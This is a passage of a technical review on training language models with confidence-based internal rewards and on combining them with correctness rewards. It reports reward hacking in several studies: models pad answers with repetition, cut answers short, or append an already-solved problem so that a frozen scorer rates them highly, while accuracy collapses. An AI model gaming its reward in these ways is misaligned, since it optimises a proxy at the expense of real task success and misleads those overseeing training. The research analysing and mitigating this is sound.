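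Sharpening alone would not make a model collapse. If the majority answer to every problem stays the same, accuracy on the training problems should rise to the accuracy of the untrained model's majority vote and level off. For the Llama model that Kang and colleagues tested, accuracy would rise from 48% to about 63%. Yet in one extreme test, He and colleagues sampled rollouts once for 1,024 problems and made 1,024 updates on those fixed votes. The vote reward reached its maximum, and accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell to zero. A fall that large must come from something the theorem leaves out, such as updates on one problem changing the answers to others.

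### Why accuracy rises first

Accuracy can also rise and then fall on a single problem if the answer the model is most confident in is rare and wrong. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three possible answers: a common wrong one with a confidence score of 0, the correct one with a score of 1, and a rare wrong one with a score of 2. Training on self-certainty raises a single parameter $\theta$. Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{\theta \times \text{score}}$, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1.

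| $\theta$ | Common wrong answer (score 0) | Correct answer (score 1) | Rare wrong answer (score 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 2.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.88 |

Probability first moves from the common wrong answer to the correct one, then from the correct one to the rare wrong one. Average confidence keeps rising even as accuracy falls. At the start, the correct answer has a higher confidence score than average, so confidence and correctness have a positive covariance, and a designer who checked the untrained model would approve the reward. The covariance turns negative at $\theta = 2.19$, when the average score passes the correct answer's score of 1. The example has no KL penalty and is far simpler than a language model, but it shows that checking the covariance only once can be misleading.

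Experiments produce the same curve. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once using the model's majority vote as the reward and once using reference answers. At first, training with the vote matched or beat training with reference answers on three sets of competition problems. Later, the vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the votes agreed less and less with the true answers. They then varied the sampling temperature, the batch size per update, the KL penalty and the number of rollouts for five confidence rewards. Performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. When they combined the most stable settings, training still collapsed around step 1,000, after roughly four passes through the data.

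The decline came much sooner in Zhang and colleagues' runs. They trained three Qwen models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters on MATH with self-certainty and two entropy rewards. The models improved for about 20 updates and then got worse, in some cases ending below their starting accuracy. Most of the early gain came from following instructions better, such as giving the answer in the required format, and only a little came from better reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math, which had already been trained extensively on mathematics, was an exception and kept improving.

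Zhang and colleagues think that a model's starting entropy decides whether it benefits. Base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, start with high entropy and have more to gain. But He and colleagues found that high entropy did not protect base models from collapse. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the vote, almost none of the rewards matched the true answers by step 40, while a version with prior instruction training improved at first and collapsed later. A 1.5-billion-parameter base Qwen2.5 model failed by step 200, while a model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was still getting more than 80% correct rewards when the run ended. Both findings could be true if base models gain quickly from learning the format but then have less reliable votes to learn from. He and colleagues also use the step at which a model collapses to predict how much it would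 gain from correctness rewards.

They also trained the model on each of 25 MATH500 problems separately, with average log-probability as the reward. They tracked the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely token. After 100 passes, that answer had changed between right and wrong on only 3 problems. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its first answer. Whether an answer became right or wrong depended on the highest-scoring rollouts. On the two problems that went from wrong to right, the highest-scoring rollout was usually correct, while on the one that went from right to wrong, it kept switching between correct and wrong.

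Training on a problem where the model favours a wrong answer can still help it solve other problems. He et al. took six problems whose highest-scoring rollouts were mostly wrong and trained on each separately. In every case, the model learned to solve two other problems. But it had also learned to solve those two when trained on them directly, so they were easy cases for sharpening. The result shows that training on one problem can affect others, but gives little indication of how often the effect is helpful.

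### Small training sets

Training on few problems can avoid collapse. He and colleagues repeated the vote experiment with random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, making 600 updates each time. Accuracy stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but runs with 512 or more collapsed. The results for 32 and 512 problems held across three random seeds. The researchers suggest that the model overfits a small set locally and changes little elsewhere. Consistent with this, the KL divergence from the starting model reached only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

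A simpler mechanism may contribute. Once all eight rollouts for a problem agree, they all receive the same vote reward and GRPO makes no update. With 32 problems per update, the smallest run trained on every problem 600 times, and its rollouts soon agreed on all of them. The largest run trained on each problem about once, so it kept reaching new problems on which the rollouts disagreed. If this is the main reason, the exception should not extend to self-certainty or entropy, because those scores almost always differ between rollouts.

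*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* reports a partial test of this, in which a model was trained on the 279 problems of a LiveCodeBench test set with four such continuous rewards. The decline was slower than on a larger training set, but answers became much shorter around step 70, and with self-certainty as the reward, accuracy on the test set fell from 16% to 10%. The test is only partial because 279 problems is more than the 128 that were safe with the vote.

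He et al. also picked 32 problems on which the vote was nearly always wrong. After 100 updates, none of the votes matched the true answer, yet accuracy on two other sets of competition problems improved. The model can't have learned any correct answers from these rewards. The gain more likely came from more decisive or better-formatted answers, so a small improvement early in training on confidence is weak evidence that the rewards were accurate.

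### What collapse looks like

The most detailed measurements come from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (June 2026). The experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on 6,753 programming problems with sixteen rollouts each and no KL penalty. Separate runs used self-certainty, token entropy, average log-probability, the gap between the top two tokens, and correctness. The ranges cover the four confidence rewards:

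| | Early in the confidence runs | Confidence rewards, step 100 | Correctness reward, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | about 7,300 | 731–1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Trajectory entropy | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 30.6–36.2 | 24.5 |
| Reasoning words | 12.5 | 4.2–5.3 | 11.4 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

Answers shrank to a seventh of their length or less, even though all four of these rewards are averages over tokens, which don't inherently favour short answers as a product of token probabilities does. This is probably because working out an approach involves many uncertain choices, while the finished program is mostly predictable syntax, so a model that skips the working-out raises its average. A steady fall in length when the problems have not become easier is a warning sign.

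Averages can also make answers longer, by rewarding predictable padding. According to the paper's appendix, the token entropy, log-probability and top-two runs with sixteen rollouts ended with answers of about 8,000 tokens or more, close to the limit of 8,192, while those with eight or twelve rollouts ended with short answers. This is hard to reconcile with the main comparison, which also used sixteen rollouts but had short answers for all four rewards. A monitor that checks only for short answers would miss this padding.

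Repetition is the easiest way to produce such padding. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the model gives a very high probability to its appearing again, so every further copy raises the average confidence. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already repeated itself at times, to lower its token entropy. After a few updates, it wrote the same character over and over, whatever the prompt. He and colleagues compared five rewards. Training on the two entropy-based rewards also failed because the model repeated itself, and training on raw probability failed because its answers became short. Performance declined most slowly with self-certainty and the vote.

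A model trained on its own confidence can produce repetition that looks like careful work. Lu and colleagues asked a model trained with Intuitor to add up the proper divisors of 284 and then repeat the process on the result. The best checkpoint, saved at step 20, answered correctly. At step 115, the model repeatedly checked its list of divisors but left out 142, even though it had just calculated that 284 / 2 = 142. Its average self-certainty had risen from 93.7 to 101.6.

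Overconfidence is harder to spot by reading the model's output. In the code runs, confidence rose for correct and incorrect programs alike, and the two distributions overlapped more than they did after correctness training. Average confidence therefore doesn't show whether training is going well. A designer needs some labelled problems to plot confidence separately for right and wrong answers and check whether the gap is shrinking.

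The fall in reasoning words has a similar cause. Words such as "but", "wait" and "because" often come at points where the argument could go several ways and the model's entropy is high. Zhang and colleagues found that these words became rarer during training on confidence rewards. In the code experiment the figure fell from 12.5 to about 5, but the paper calls it a density in one place and a count in another. If it is a count per answer, reasoning words fell by less than answer length did, and the drop is partly due to shorter answers.

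Accuracy declined later than these signs might suggest. On LiveCodeBench, the token entropy run reached 16.6% accuracy at step 30, compared with 15.4% for the correctness run at step 100. The self-certainty run had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. A KL penalty of 0.005 slowed the changes but did not stop them. Making three passes over each batch of rollouts sped up the collapse of the token entropy run, which ended at 8.3%. With looser clipping, the same change raised the correctness run to 17.7%, so a setting that helps with one reward can hurt with the other. In several cases, resuming training with correctness rewards after a collapse restored only part of the lost accuracy.

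Larger models did not always collapse. Qwen3-4B scored 41.5% on one version of LiveCodeBench when trained on self-certainty and 34.6% when trained on correctness, and the lead lasted until the run ended at step 105. On a newer version, the scores were nearly equal, at 26.3% and 26.5%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for code did collapse, so size alone does not explain the difference. For that model and the 1.5-billion-parameter one, random rewards worked about as well as confidence rewards, or better.

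### Two ways to exploit self-certainty

Self-certainty was among the most stable measures in these comparisons, but Zhao and colleagues found two set-ups in which the model exploited it. In one, a frozen copy of the starting model computed the scores. At around step 100, the model in training began to append a second problem, already solved, to its answers. The frozen copy gave this extra text high confidence scores, which raised the average. Answers suddenly became longer and accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when the model in training computed its own scores.

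Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer along with the policy prevents this kind of exploitation, but the results from their larger models cast some doubt on that. With the original settings, the 7-billion-parameter model solved the given problem and then went on to an unrelated one. It did this before any training, and Intuitor strengthened the habit even though the scorer was up to date. The simpler prompt and lower learning rate mentioned earlier, together with sixteen rollouts per problem, stopped this. An up-to-date scorer may remove one opportunity for exploitation, but it can still reward a bad habit the model already has.

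In the other set-up, Zhao and colleagues used self-certainty directly as a loss, and accuracy rose and then collapsed. GRPO treats the score as a fixed number for each rollout, whereas a loss lets the gradient pass through the score itself. Training can then change the probabilities at every position in whatever way raises self-certainty fastest. Making unlikely tokens even less likely raises self-certainty without changing the answer. Direct optimisation can still work for a short time, as it did when Agarwal and colleagues trained a model to lower its own entropy.

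### Does training make confidence more or less informative?

The original Intuitor experiments suggest that training a model on self-certainty makes its self-certainty a better guide to correctness. On MATH500, Zhao and colleagues found that self-certainty separated right from wrong answers most clearly in the model trained on it, ahead of the model trained on correctness. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* reported the reverse on LiveCodeBench, where, after 105 updates, confidence separated right from wrong programs better in the model trained on correctness. The two papers share two authors, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song, and use the same statistical test, so a difference in method is unlikely to explain the conflicting results.

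Timing is a better explanation. The Intuitor run lasted 58 updates and had a KL penalty. The code run had no penalty, and by step 105 its answers had already shrunk to a fraction of their original length. Confidence may well get better at separating correct from incorrect answers at first, while the model learns to answer properly, and get worse once the model becomes highly confident in all its answers. The tasks also differ, and only repeated measurements within one run would show which factor matters. Both comparisons pool answers to different problems, so they do not show how well confidence ranks answers to the same problem, which is the only ranking GRPO uses.

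The code result is partly encouraging for combining the rewards. Correctness training did not destroy the information in the model's confidence, so a confidence reward might stay useful for longer in a run where most of the reward comes from correctness.

### Is collapse inevitable?

He et al. say that collapse is inevitable with internal rewards and that tuning only changes when it happens. In October 2026, Lu et al. published Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), a method that they say keeps its gains. SIF also relies on self-certainty alone, but it uses more than its average.

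The method sorts the self-certainty scores of all the tokens in a rollout from highest to lowest and averages them in ten windows of 100 tokens, spread evenly over the sorted list. One rollout beats another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten windows. A rollout gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the other rollouts for the same problem, and 0 otherwise. If no rollout reaches that threshold, all the rewards are 0 and the model makes no update on that problem. The method excludes answers shorter than 550 tokens from both the comparison and the update. A few very confident stretches therefore can't earn the reward by themselves, and the model has no direct incentive to write very short answers.

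Lu and colleagues chose the windows by rewarding different parts of the list of tokens, sorted by certainty. Rewarding the most certain tenth gave quick gains followed by a steep decline. Rewarding the least certain tenth preserved more of the gains, and accuracy was about 60% at the end. This may be because padding an answer does less to raise the model's confidence in its least certain tokens.

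They trained three models on MATH with SIF and other rewards. These are average scores in per cent on twelve mathematics and science benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Intuitor, best checkpoint | SIF, best checkpoint | SIF, last checkpoint | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 26.9 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 39.1 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
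| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 46.6 | 45.3 | 43.8 |

SIF's last checkpoints beat Intuitor's best ones, and on both Qwen models SIF also beat correctness rewards. Its scores fell by about a point between the best and last checkpoints on two models. During training on Qwen3-1.7B, SIF's share of correct rollouts fell from 75.2% midway to 71.1% at the end, while Intuitor's fell from 68.6% to 24.6%. In another measurement of Intuitor on the same model, accuracy on validation problems fell from 73.4% at step 30 to zero at step 80, while self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5.

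Lu and colleagues tested whether simpler changes to Intuitor would work as well as SIF. Randomly discarding 10%, 20% or 40% of the rollouts left final accuracy at 0%, 3% and 15%. Giving a reward of 1 to the two most self-certain rollouts in each group of eight worked better at first, reaching 75.9%, but accuracy ended at 6.1%. So neither smaller updates nor all-or-nothing rewards explain SIF's stability.

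The test of SIF's separate parts is less convincing because it lasted only 40 updates, evidently too few to tell a stable reward from an unstable one. The model trained on unlabelled test problems, and a version without the windows averaged 46.8% over five benchmarks, close to full SIF's 47.2%. That version rewards a response for beating three quarters of the other seven in its group on average self-certainty, which means ranking in the top two. A model trained with practically the same reward fell to 6.1% in the longer run on MATH.

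The main experiment has the same weakness on a larger scale. In this paper, "sustained" means 115 updates, one pass through MATH, with one random seed. The most stable run by He and colleagues lasted until around step 1,000, so it would also have looked sustained at step 115. The learning rate in the SIF runs fell towards zero by the final step, which limited how much the model could change near the end. Intuitor collapsed under the same schedule, so SIF does delay the decline, but Lu and colleagues do not prove that training stays stable.

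He and colleagues' claim also goes beyond their evidence. They tested five rewards that all keep ranking rollouts as long as the model's answers differ, and their runs on small training sets stayed stable for 600 updates. A reward like SIF's, which often doesn't rank the rollouts, might sharpen the model so slowly that a run of practical length ends before training becomes unstable. Running SIF on thousands of problems for at least 1,000 updates, at a constant learning rate, would properly test both claims.

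## Adding the two rewards, and how one crowds out the other

Models trained on internal rewards alone tend to collapse because they can raise those rewards by repeating themselves or cutting their answers short. Neither raises a correctness reward, so adding one should help. But the confidence reward can still dominate the sum. It can change which rollouts score highest, and it can account for most of each update even when correct rollouts score above incorrect ones.

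### Which rollouts the sum ranks highest

Under $R = r + \lambda u$, a confident wrong answer can outscore a less confident right one. To rule this out for every pair of rollouts in a group, the weight has to satisfy

$$\lambda\,(u_{\max} - u_{\min}) < 1$$

where $u_{\max}$ and $u_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest confidence scores in the group. If the checker gives wrong answers −1, as in *DAPO*, the limit is 2.

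The condition is easy to meet when the confidence measure has a fixed range. The share of the group that gives the same answer lies between 0 and 1, so any $\lambda$ below 1 works. Ranks spaced from −1 to 1 have a range of 2, so $\lambda$ has to stay below 0.5. Self-certainty has no upper limit, so the largest safe $\lambda$ depends on the scores in the group. If they run from 22 to 26, $\lambda$ has to be below 0.25, and if one rollout starts repeating itself and reaches 36, the limit drops to 0.07. A weight that was safe for the untrained model can therefore become unsafe during training. Capping the confidence scores would prevent this.

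*ICPO* (2025) limits the internal reward separately for each response. Its external reward is weighted 90% on the right answer and 10% on the right format. The internal reward scores the model's preferences among the responses in a group. The method clips each response's internal score according to that response's external reward, so that the internal reward cannot dominate.

If the condition holds and the model can solve a problem at all, the highest-scoring rollout is always correct. Among correct rollouts, the most confident one still scores highest, so some sharpening continues.

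### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Adding a bonus to guide learning is an old practice called reward shaping, and the bonus can draw the learner away from the goal. Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a cyclist who gets a reward of −1 for every step and 100 for reaching a goal. The designer then adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A loop with as many steps forward as back now has a positive total reward, so riding in circles forever yields more than reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when their simulated cyclist rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

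Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the difference whenever the system moves from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. In the bicycle example, a step forward then earns 3 and a step back loses 3, so a loop earns nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that the best policy with such a bonus is also the best without it. They also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of change can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer assumes something more about the task.

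Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from the value of each action in state $s$ gives exactly that action's value in the task with the bonus. Every action loses the same amount, so the best one stays the best. Nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

For a language model, the state is the problem plus the text so far, and each token moves the model to a new state. Without discounting, the bonuses over a rollout add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. The theorem requires the potential at the end to be zero, so the total is $-\Phi(\text{problem})$. Every rollout for the same problem gets this total, so GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group mean. A potential-based confidence bonus would therefore have no effect on ordinary GRPO, which uses only each rollout's total reward. It could help a method that gives each step its own reward.

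The confidence rewards used in practice differ between finished rollouts, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover them. They also violate its assumption that $\Phi$ is a fixed function of the state. A confidence score depends on the model's current parameters, so the same text gets a different score after each update. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* reports a general rise in confidence, after which a score that was unusually high at the start could be ordinary. Because the bonus changes during training, there is no single shaped task whose best policy could be compared with the original task's. Later extensions of the theorem allow potentials that depend on more than the state, but they still require a condition on the bonus's total by the end of the episode.

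The converse doesn't apply under the ordering condition, because that condition assumes more about the task. It assumes that correctness is worth exactly 1 and that the confidence bonus varies too little to offset this. The bonus can then change which correct answer is best, but it can't make a wrong answer best.

### Constraining the bonus by what it costs

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, accept that the bonus biases training and try to remove the bias only where it does harm. They worked on video games, where the bonus is an internal reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. In their illustration, the goal is at the top of a map, and objects in a corridor at the bottom change position every episode, so they always look new. A system trained on the sum of the two rewards can spend all its time in the corridor and never find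 the goal.

Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), adds a constraint. The policy trained on both rewards has to earn as much external reward as the best policy trained on the external reward alone. Nobody knows that maximum in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the external reward and uses it as a stand-in. The combined reward becomes

$$(1+\alpha)\,r_{\text{external}} + r_{\text{internal}}$$

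and the method adjusts $\alpha$ as training goes on. If the mixed policy earns less external reward than its rival, $\alpha$ rises and the external reward counts for more. If the mixed policy earns more, $\alpha$ falls. The two policies share most of one network, and training switches between them whenever the current one stops improving.

Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game, and estimated the probability that one method beats another on a game. The plain sum had a 0.49 probability of beating training on the external reward alone, because it helped in some games and hurt in others. EIPO had a 0.65 probability of beating the same baseline, and a 0.59 probability of beating a bonus that shrinks on a fixed schedule. In most games $\alpha$ rose over time, but in some it fell. In one of these, Carnival, performance jumped near the end as the bonus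 regained influence. Chen and colleagues also searched over fixed values of $\lambda$ on a smaller set of games and found none that helped consistently.

The main obstacle to using EIPO on a language model is the extra compute for the second policy, which needs its own updates and rollouts. An approximation that needs less compute would be to record the accuracy curve of one correctness-only run and raise the weight on correctness whenever the combined run falls below that curve. How well EIPO works also seems to depend on the bonus it controls. Chen and colleagues got less consistent gains when they used a different novelty measure with the same settings. A confidence bonus may be harder to control than a novelty bonus, because a novelty bonus usually shrinks as situations become familiar, while a confidence bonus grows as the model becomes more confident.

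### Four rollouts, three sets of updates

Rankings are only part of the problem, because GRPO converts rewards into advantages before updating the model. Suppose only the first of four rollouts in a group is correct, so the correctness rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The self-certainty scores are 22, 25, 24 and 26.

With $\lambda = 1$, the sums are 23, 25, 24 and 26, with a mean of 24.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12. The only correct answer therefore gets an advantage of −1.34, the lowest in the group, so the update makes it less likely.

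The cause is that self-certainty varies more than correctness in this group, with standard deviations of 1.48 and 0.43. *MO-GRPO* (2025) describes the general problem that when a designer sums several rewards, GRPO's advantage depends most on whichever varies most. Its method reweights each reward according to its variance, so that a change of units no longer affects the result. In tests on translation and instruction following, it avoided the reward hacking that the plain sum produced.

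Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, published by NVIDIA in January, also adjust for spread. Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization normalises each reward within the group first and adds the results afterwards:

$$A_i = w_r\,\frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} + w_u\,\frac{u_i - \text{mean}(u)}{\text{std}(u)}$$

It then rescales all the advantages in the batch together, which keeps their overall size steady however many rewards there are. Before that last step, the four rollouts compare as follows:

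| | Right answer | Wrong answer A | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-certainty | 22 | 25 | 24 | 26 |
| Summed, then normalised | −1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 1.34 |
| Normalised separately, equal weights | 0.21 | −0.07 | −0.75 | 0.61 |
| Normalised separately, confidence at half weight | 0.97 | −0.32 | −0.66 | 0.01 |

With equal weights, the update now favours the right answer, but it favours the most confident wrong answer more. Halving the weight on confidence puts the right answer clearly first. Wrong answer C still has a very slightly positive advantage, which becomes negative only when the weight is below 0.49.

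These results follow from the ordering condition. Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation amounts to choosing a new $\lambda$ for every problem:

$$\lambda_{\text{effective}} = \frac{w_u}{w_r}\cdot\frac{\text{std}(r)}{\text{std}(u)}$$

In this group, equal weights give an effective $\lambda$ of 0.29, just above the limit of 0.25. Half weight gives 0.15, so the plain sum with $\lambda = 0.15$ would have produced the same ranking. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) makes this criticism in general terms, arguing that separate normalisation still weights the rewards implicitly and that their gradients still interfere if the rewards conflict.

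The automatic weighting can also make things worse. Suppose the self-certainty scores were 24.22, 24.25, 24.24 and 24.26. These differences are probably meaningless, and the plain sum with $\lambda = 1$ would put the right answer far ahead. But separate normalisation stretches them to the same spread as before, so the advantages are exactly those in the table. With equal weights, the wrong answer comes out ahead again. Setting a minimum value for the standard deviation of the confidence scores would prevent noise from getting full weight.

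A safe weight does exist for any group size. After normalisation, a right answer's correctness score is always at least 2 above a wrong one's, and it is exactly 2 when half the group is right. The normalised confidence scores of $G$ rollouts can span at most $\sqrt{2G}$. Every right answer therefore outranks every wrong one if

$$\frac{w_u}{w_r} < \sqrt{\frac{2}{G}}$$

This is 0.71 for groups of four, 0.5 for eight and 0.35 for sixteen. It covers the worst case, so somewhat larger weights will usually work. But equal weights, the natural default, are not guaranteed to be safe in any group larger than two.

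### When every answer is wrong

The plain sum has another problem, which no choice of $\lambda$ can fix. If every rollout is wrong, each reward is just $\lambda u_i$. The mean is then $\lambda$ times the mean confidence, and the standard deviation is $\lambda$ times the standard deviation of confidence, so

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda u_i - \lambda\,\text{mean}(u)}{\lambda\,\text{std}(u)} = \frac{u_i - \text{mean}(u)}{\text{std}(u)}$$

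When the rollouts in a group are all wrong or all right, only confidence varies, so its weight $\lambda$ cancels when the rewards are divided by their standard deviation. Even with $\lambda = 0.001$, confidence produces the same update as it would if it were the only reward, and the advantages are as large as those from a group with mixed results. The small constant that many implementations add to the denominator hardly changes this. If the constant is 0.0001 and the confidence scores have a standard deviation of 1.48, the update still has 94% of its full size.

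Meeting the ordering condition doesn't help here, because there are no right answers to rank first.

Separate normalisation keeps the weight. In an all-wrong group the correctness term is zero and the confidence term is multiplied by $w_u$, so a small weight gives a small update. The rescaling that follows applies to the whole batch, which usually includes mixed groups with larger advantages. Suppose that confidence is unrelated to correctness within the mixed groups, and let $f$ be the share of groups in which every rollout has the same correctness. With $w_r = 1$, confidence then supplies a fraction $w_u^2/(1 - f + w_u^2)$ of the variance of all the advantages in the batch:

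| Groups with uniform correctness | Plain sum, very small $\lambda$ | Separate, $w_u = 0.1$ | Separate, $w_u = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1% | 20% |
| 59% | 59% | 2% | 38% |
| 90% | 90% | 9% | 71% |

The middle row uses roughly the share that Yu and colleagues counted in an ordinary run. The bottom row could describe a model that has mastered most of its training problems. As the correctness reward stops contributing on more problems, the batch step scales up the remaining signal, so the confidence reward gains influence even though the weight stays fixed. Tracking the share of uniform groups and lowering $w_u$ as it rises would keep the balance steadier.

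Removing the division by the standard deviation, as in *Olmo 3*, also keeps $\lambda$ from cancelling. But how much each reward contributes then depends on its raw spread, so $\lambda$ has to be set with care.

Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran into the all-wrong problem in *LightningRL*. They trained diffusion language models, which can fill in several tokens at once, with one reward for correctness and another for speed. The speed reward counts the tokens filled in per pass, and the model accepts a token only if its confidence passes a threshold of 0.9, so this reward depends largely on the model's confidence. They observed that in groups without a correct answer, speed alone determined the reward, which often led to reward hacking.

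Hu and colleagues' remedy is to discard a problem unless at least one rollout is correct and the rollouts differ enough in speed. On GSM8K, training without this filter was slower, levelled off at a lower level and finally collapsed, but the experiment does not show which of the two conditions mattered. They also normalised the two rewards separately and added a loss that directly raises the probability of correct rollouts. Without that loss, accuracy drifted down. The filter also discards groups in which every rollout is wrong, which were the main reason for wanting a confidence reward. Giving these groups a small separate weight would keep some signal from them, at the risk of rewarding confident mistakes.

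### What happened when the rewards were normalised separately

Liu and colleagues started from a different problem with simply adding the rewards. Suppose there are two rollouts and two rewards, each of which is either 0 or 1. If the rollouts' total rewards are 0 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 (using the sample standard deviation). It gives the same advantages when the totals are 0 and 2, even though the better rollout has earned both rewards. GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 in that second case, so earning both rewards counts for more.

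Separate normalisation doesn't remove every tie. If three rollouts score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, the raw totals are all 1. With equal weights, the normalised scores are exact opposites, so they cancel and every advantage is zero. Liu and colleagues give this example and claim that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages, but that is true only if the weights are unequal.

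Confidence varies continuously, so exact ties are rare, but *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem remains in another form. If the other rollouts in a group stay fixed, a rollout's advantage under the plain sum depends only on its total. With $\lambda = 1$, a right answer with a self-certainty of 22 and a wrong one with 23 therefore get the same advantage. Any weighted sum treats some trade-offs as equal, and separate normalisation only changes which ones. Ye and colleagues still found that separate normalisation worked better than the plain sum for training image-captioning models on three continuous rewards.

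Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO by training Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to call software tools. The models trained for 100 steps, with a reward from −3 to 3 for the correctness of the calls and 0 or 1 for using the required format. Over five runs, the smaller model's average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with the plain sum. It used the right format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with the plain sum. The gains for the larger model were smaller.

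A third version kept the plain sum but dropped the division by the standard deviation. It reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the right format, probably because correctness has a range six times as large as format's. With the division, groups that differed only in format still produced full-size updates, because dividing cancels the reward's scale. The same thing happens with confidence when every answer in a group is wrong. Without the division, the format updates shrank and correctness crowded out format. Either reward can therefore crowd out the other, and a designer who drops the division to limit the influence of confidence may eliminate that influence instead.

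The mathematics experiments are closer to the case of confidence, because the second reward was easy to earn and could conflict with accuracy. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 1 for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens. On AIME 2024, the scores in per cent were:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy, plain sum | Accuracy, GDPO | Over 4,000 tokens: before | Plain sum | GDPO |
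|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GDPO beat the plain sum on both measures for all three models. But every trained model was less accurate on these problems than before training, even though correctness made up half of the reward. Some loss is natural, since hard problems may need long answers. Accuracy rose on several easier benchmarks. When three rewards were combined for code, GDPO mostly reduced bugs and overlong answers, and pass rates hardly differed.

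With either method, the 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full reward for length, the easier of the two, within about 100 steps, while its correctness reward fell. The correctness reward then recovered more with GDPO than with the plain sum. With the plain sum, it began to fall again after about 400 steps, and the longest answers started growing.

Liu and colleagues tried to protect accuracy by lowering the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 for the 7-billion-parameter model. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong answers on AIME changed by at most 1.3 points. The model clearly began writing longer answers again only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues conclude that when one goal is much easier than another, the model often optimizes the easier one regardless of the weights. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better.

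A reward's weight sets how strongly it influences each update, but its difficulty determines how quickly the model learns to earn it. A model can learn to write shorter answers in a few dozen updates, but it can't learn to solve competition problems that fast. Raising confidence is at least as easy as shortening answers. A confidence reward may also be more dangerous than a length reward, which stops mattering once every answer is short enough. Confidence scores keep differing, and normalising the rewards separately keeps scaling those differences up to full size.

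*CorrGRPO* (2026) adjusts GDPO's final step for the correlation between rewards. The change multiplies all the advantages in a batch by the same factor, so it affects the size of the model's update but not which rollouts the update reinforces. It therefore wouldn't stop an easier reward from crowding out the other.

### Longer runs with two internal rewards

In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) measured how unequally two rewards can contribute. They trained Qwen models without reference answers, using self-certainty and agreement as rewards. The model wrote seven rollouts for each problem in MATH. The agreement reward was the share of rollouts that gave the same final answer, plus a small reward for format.

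When Joarder and colleagues summed the rewards before normalising, the gradient from self-certainty was 10 to 20 times as large as the one from agreement throughout training. When they normalised each reward separately, the two gradients were similar in size. They measured the gradients with respect to the token log-probabilities. Both gradients then pass back through the same network to the parameters, so the ratio should be roughly the same there.

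As a result, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from a peak of 69.4% to 46.5% by step 280 with the plain sum. With separate normalisation, it peaked at 73.0% and was still 67.2% at that step.

Training was unstable with either reward alone. With self-certainty, responses shrank from about 990 tokens to about 100, and the model kept announcing a first step without ever giving an answer. With agreement, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.8% to zero between steps 120 and 140, as responses became long and rambling but ended in the same result. Joarder and colleagues argue that each reward limits the other's failure. For example, a response that confidently announces a first step but never gives an answer earns no agreement reward.

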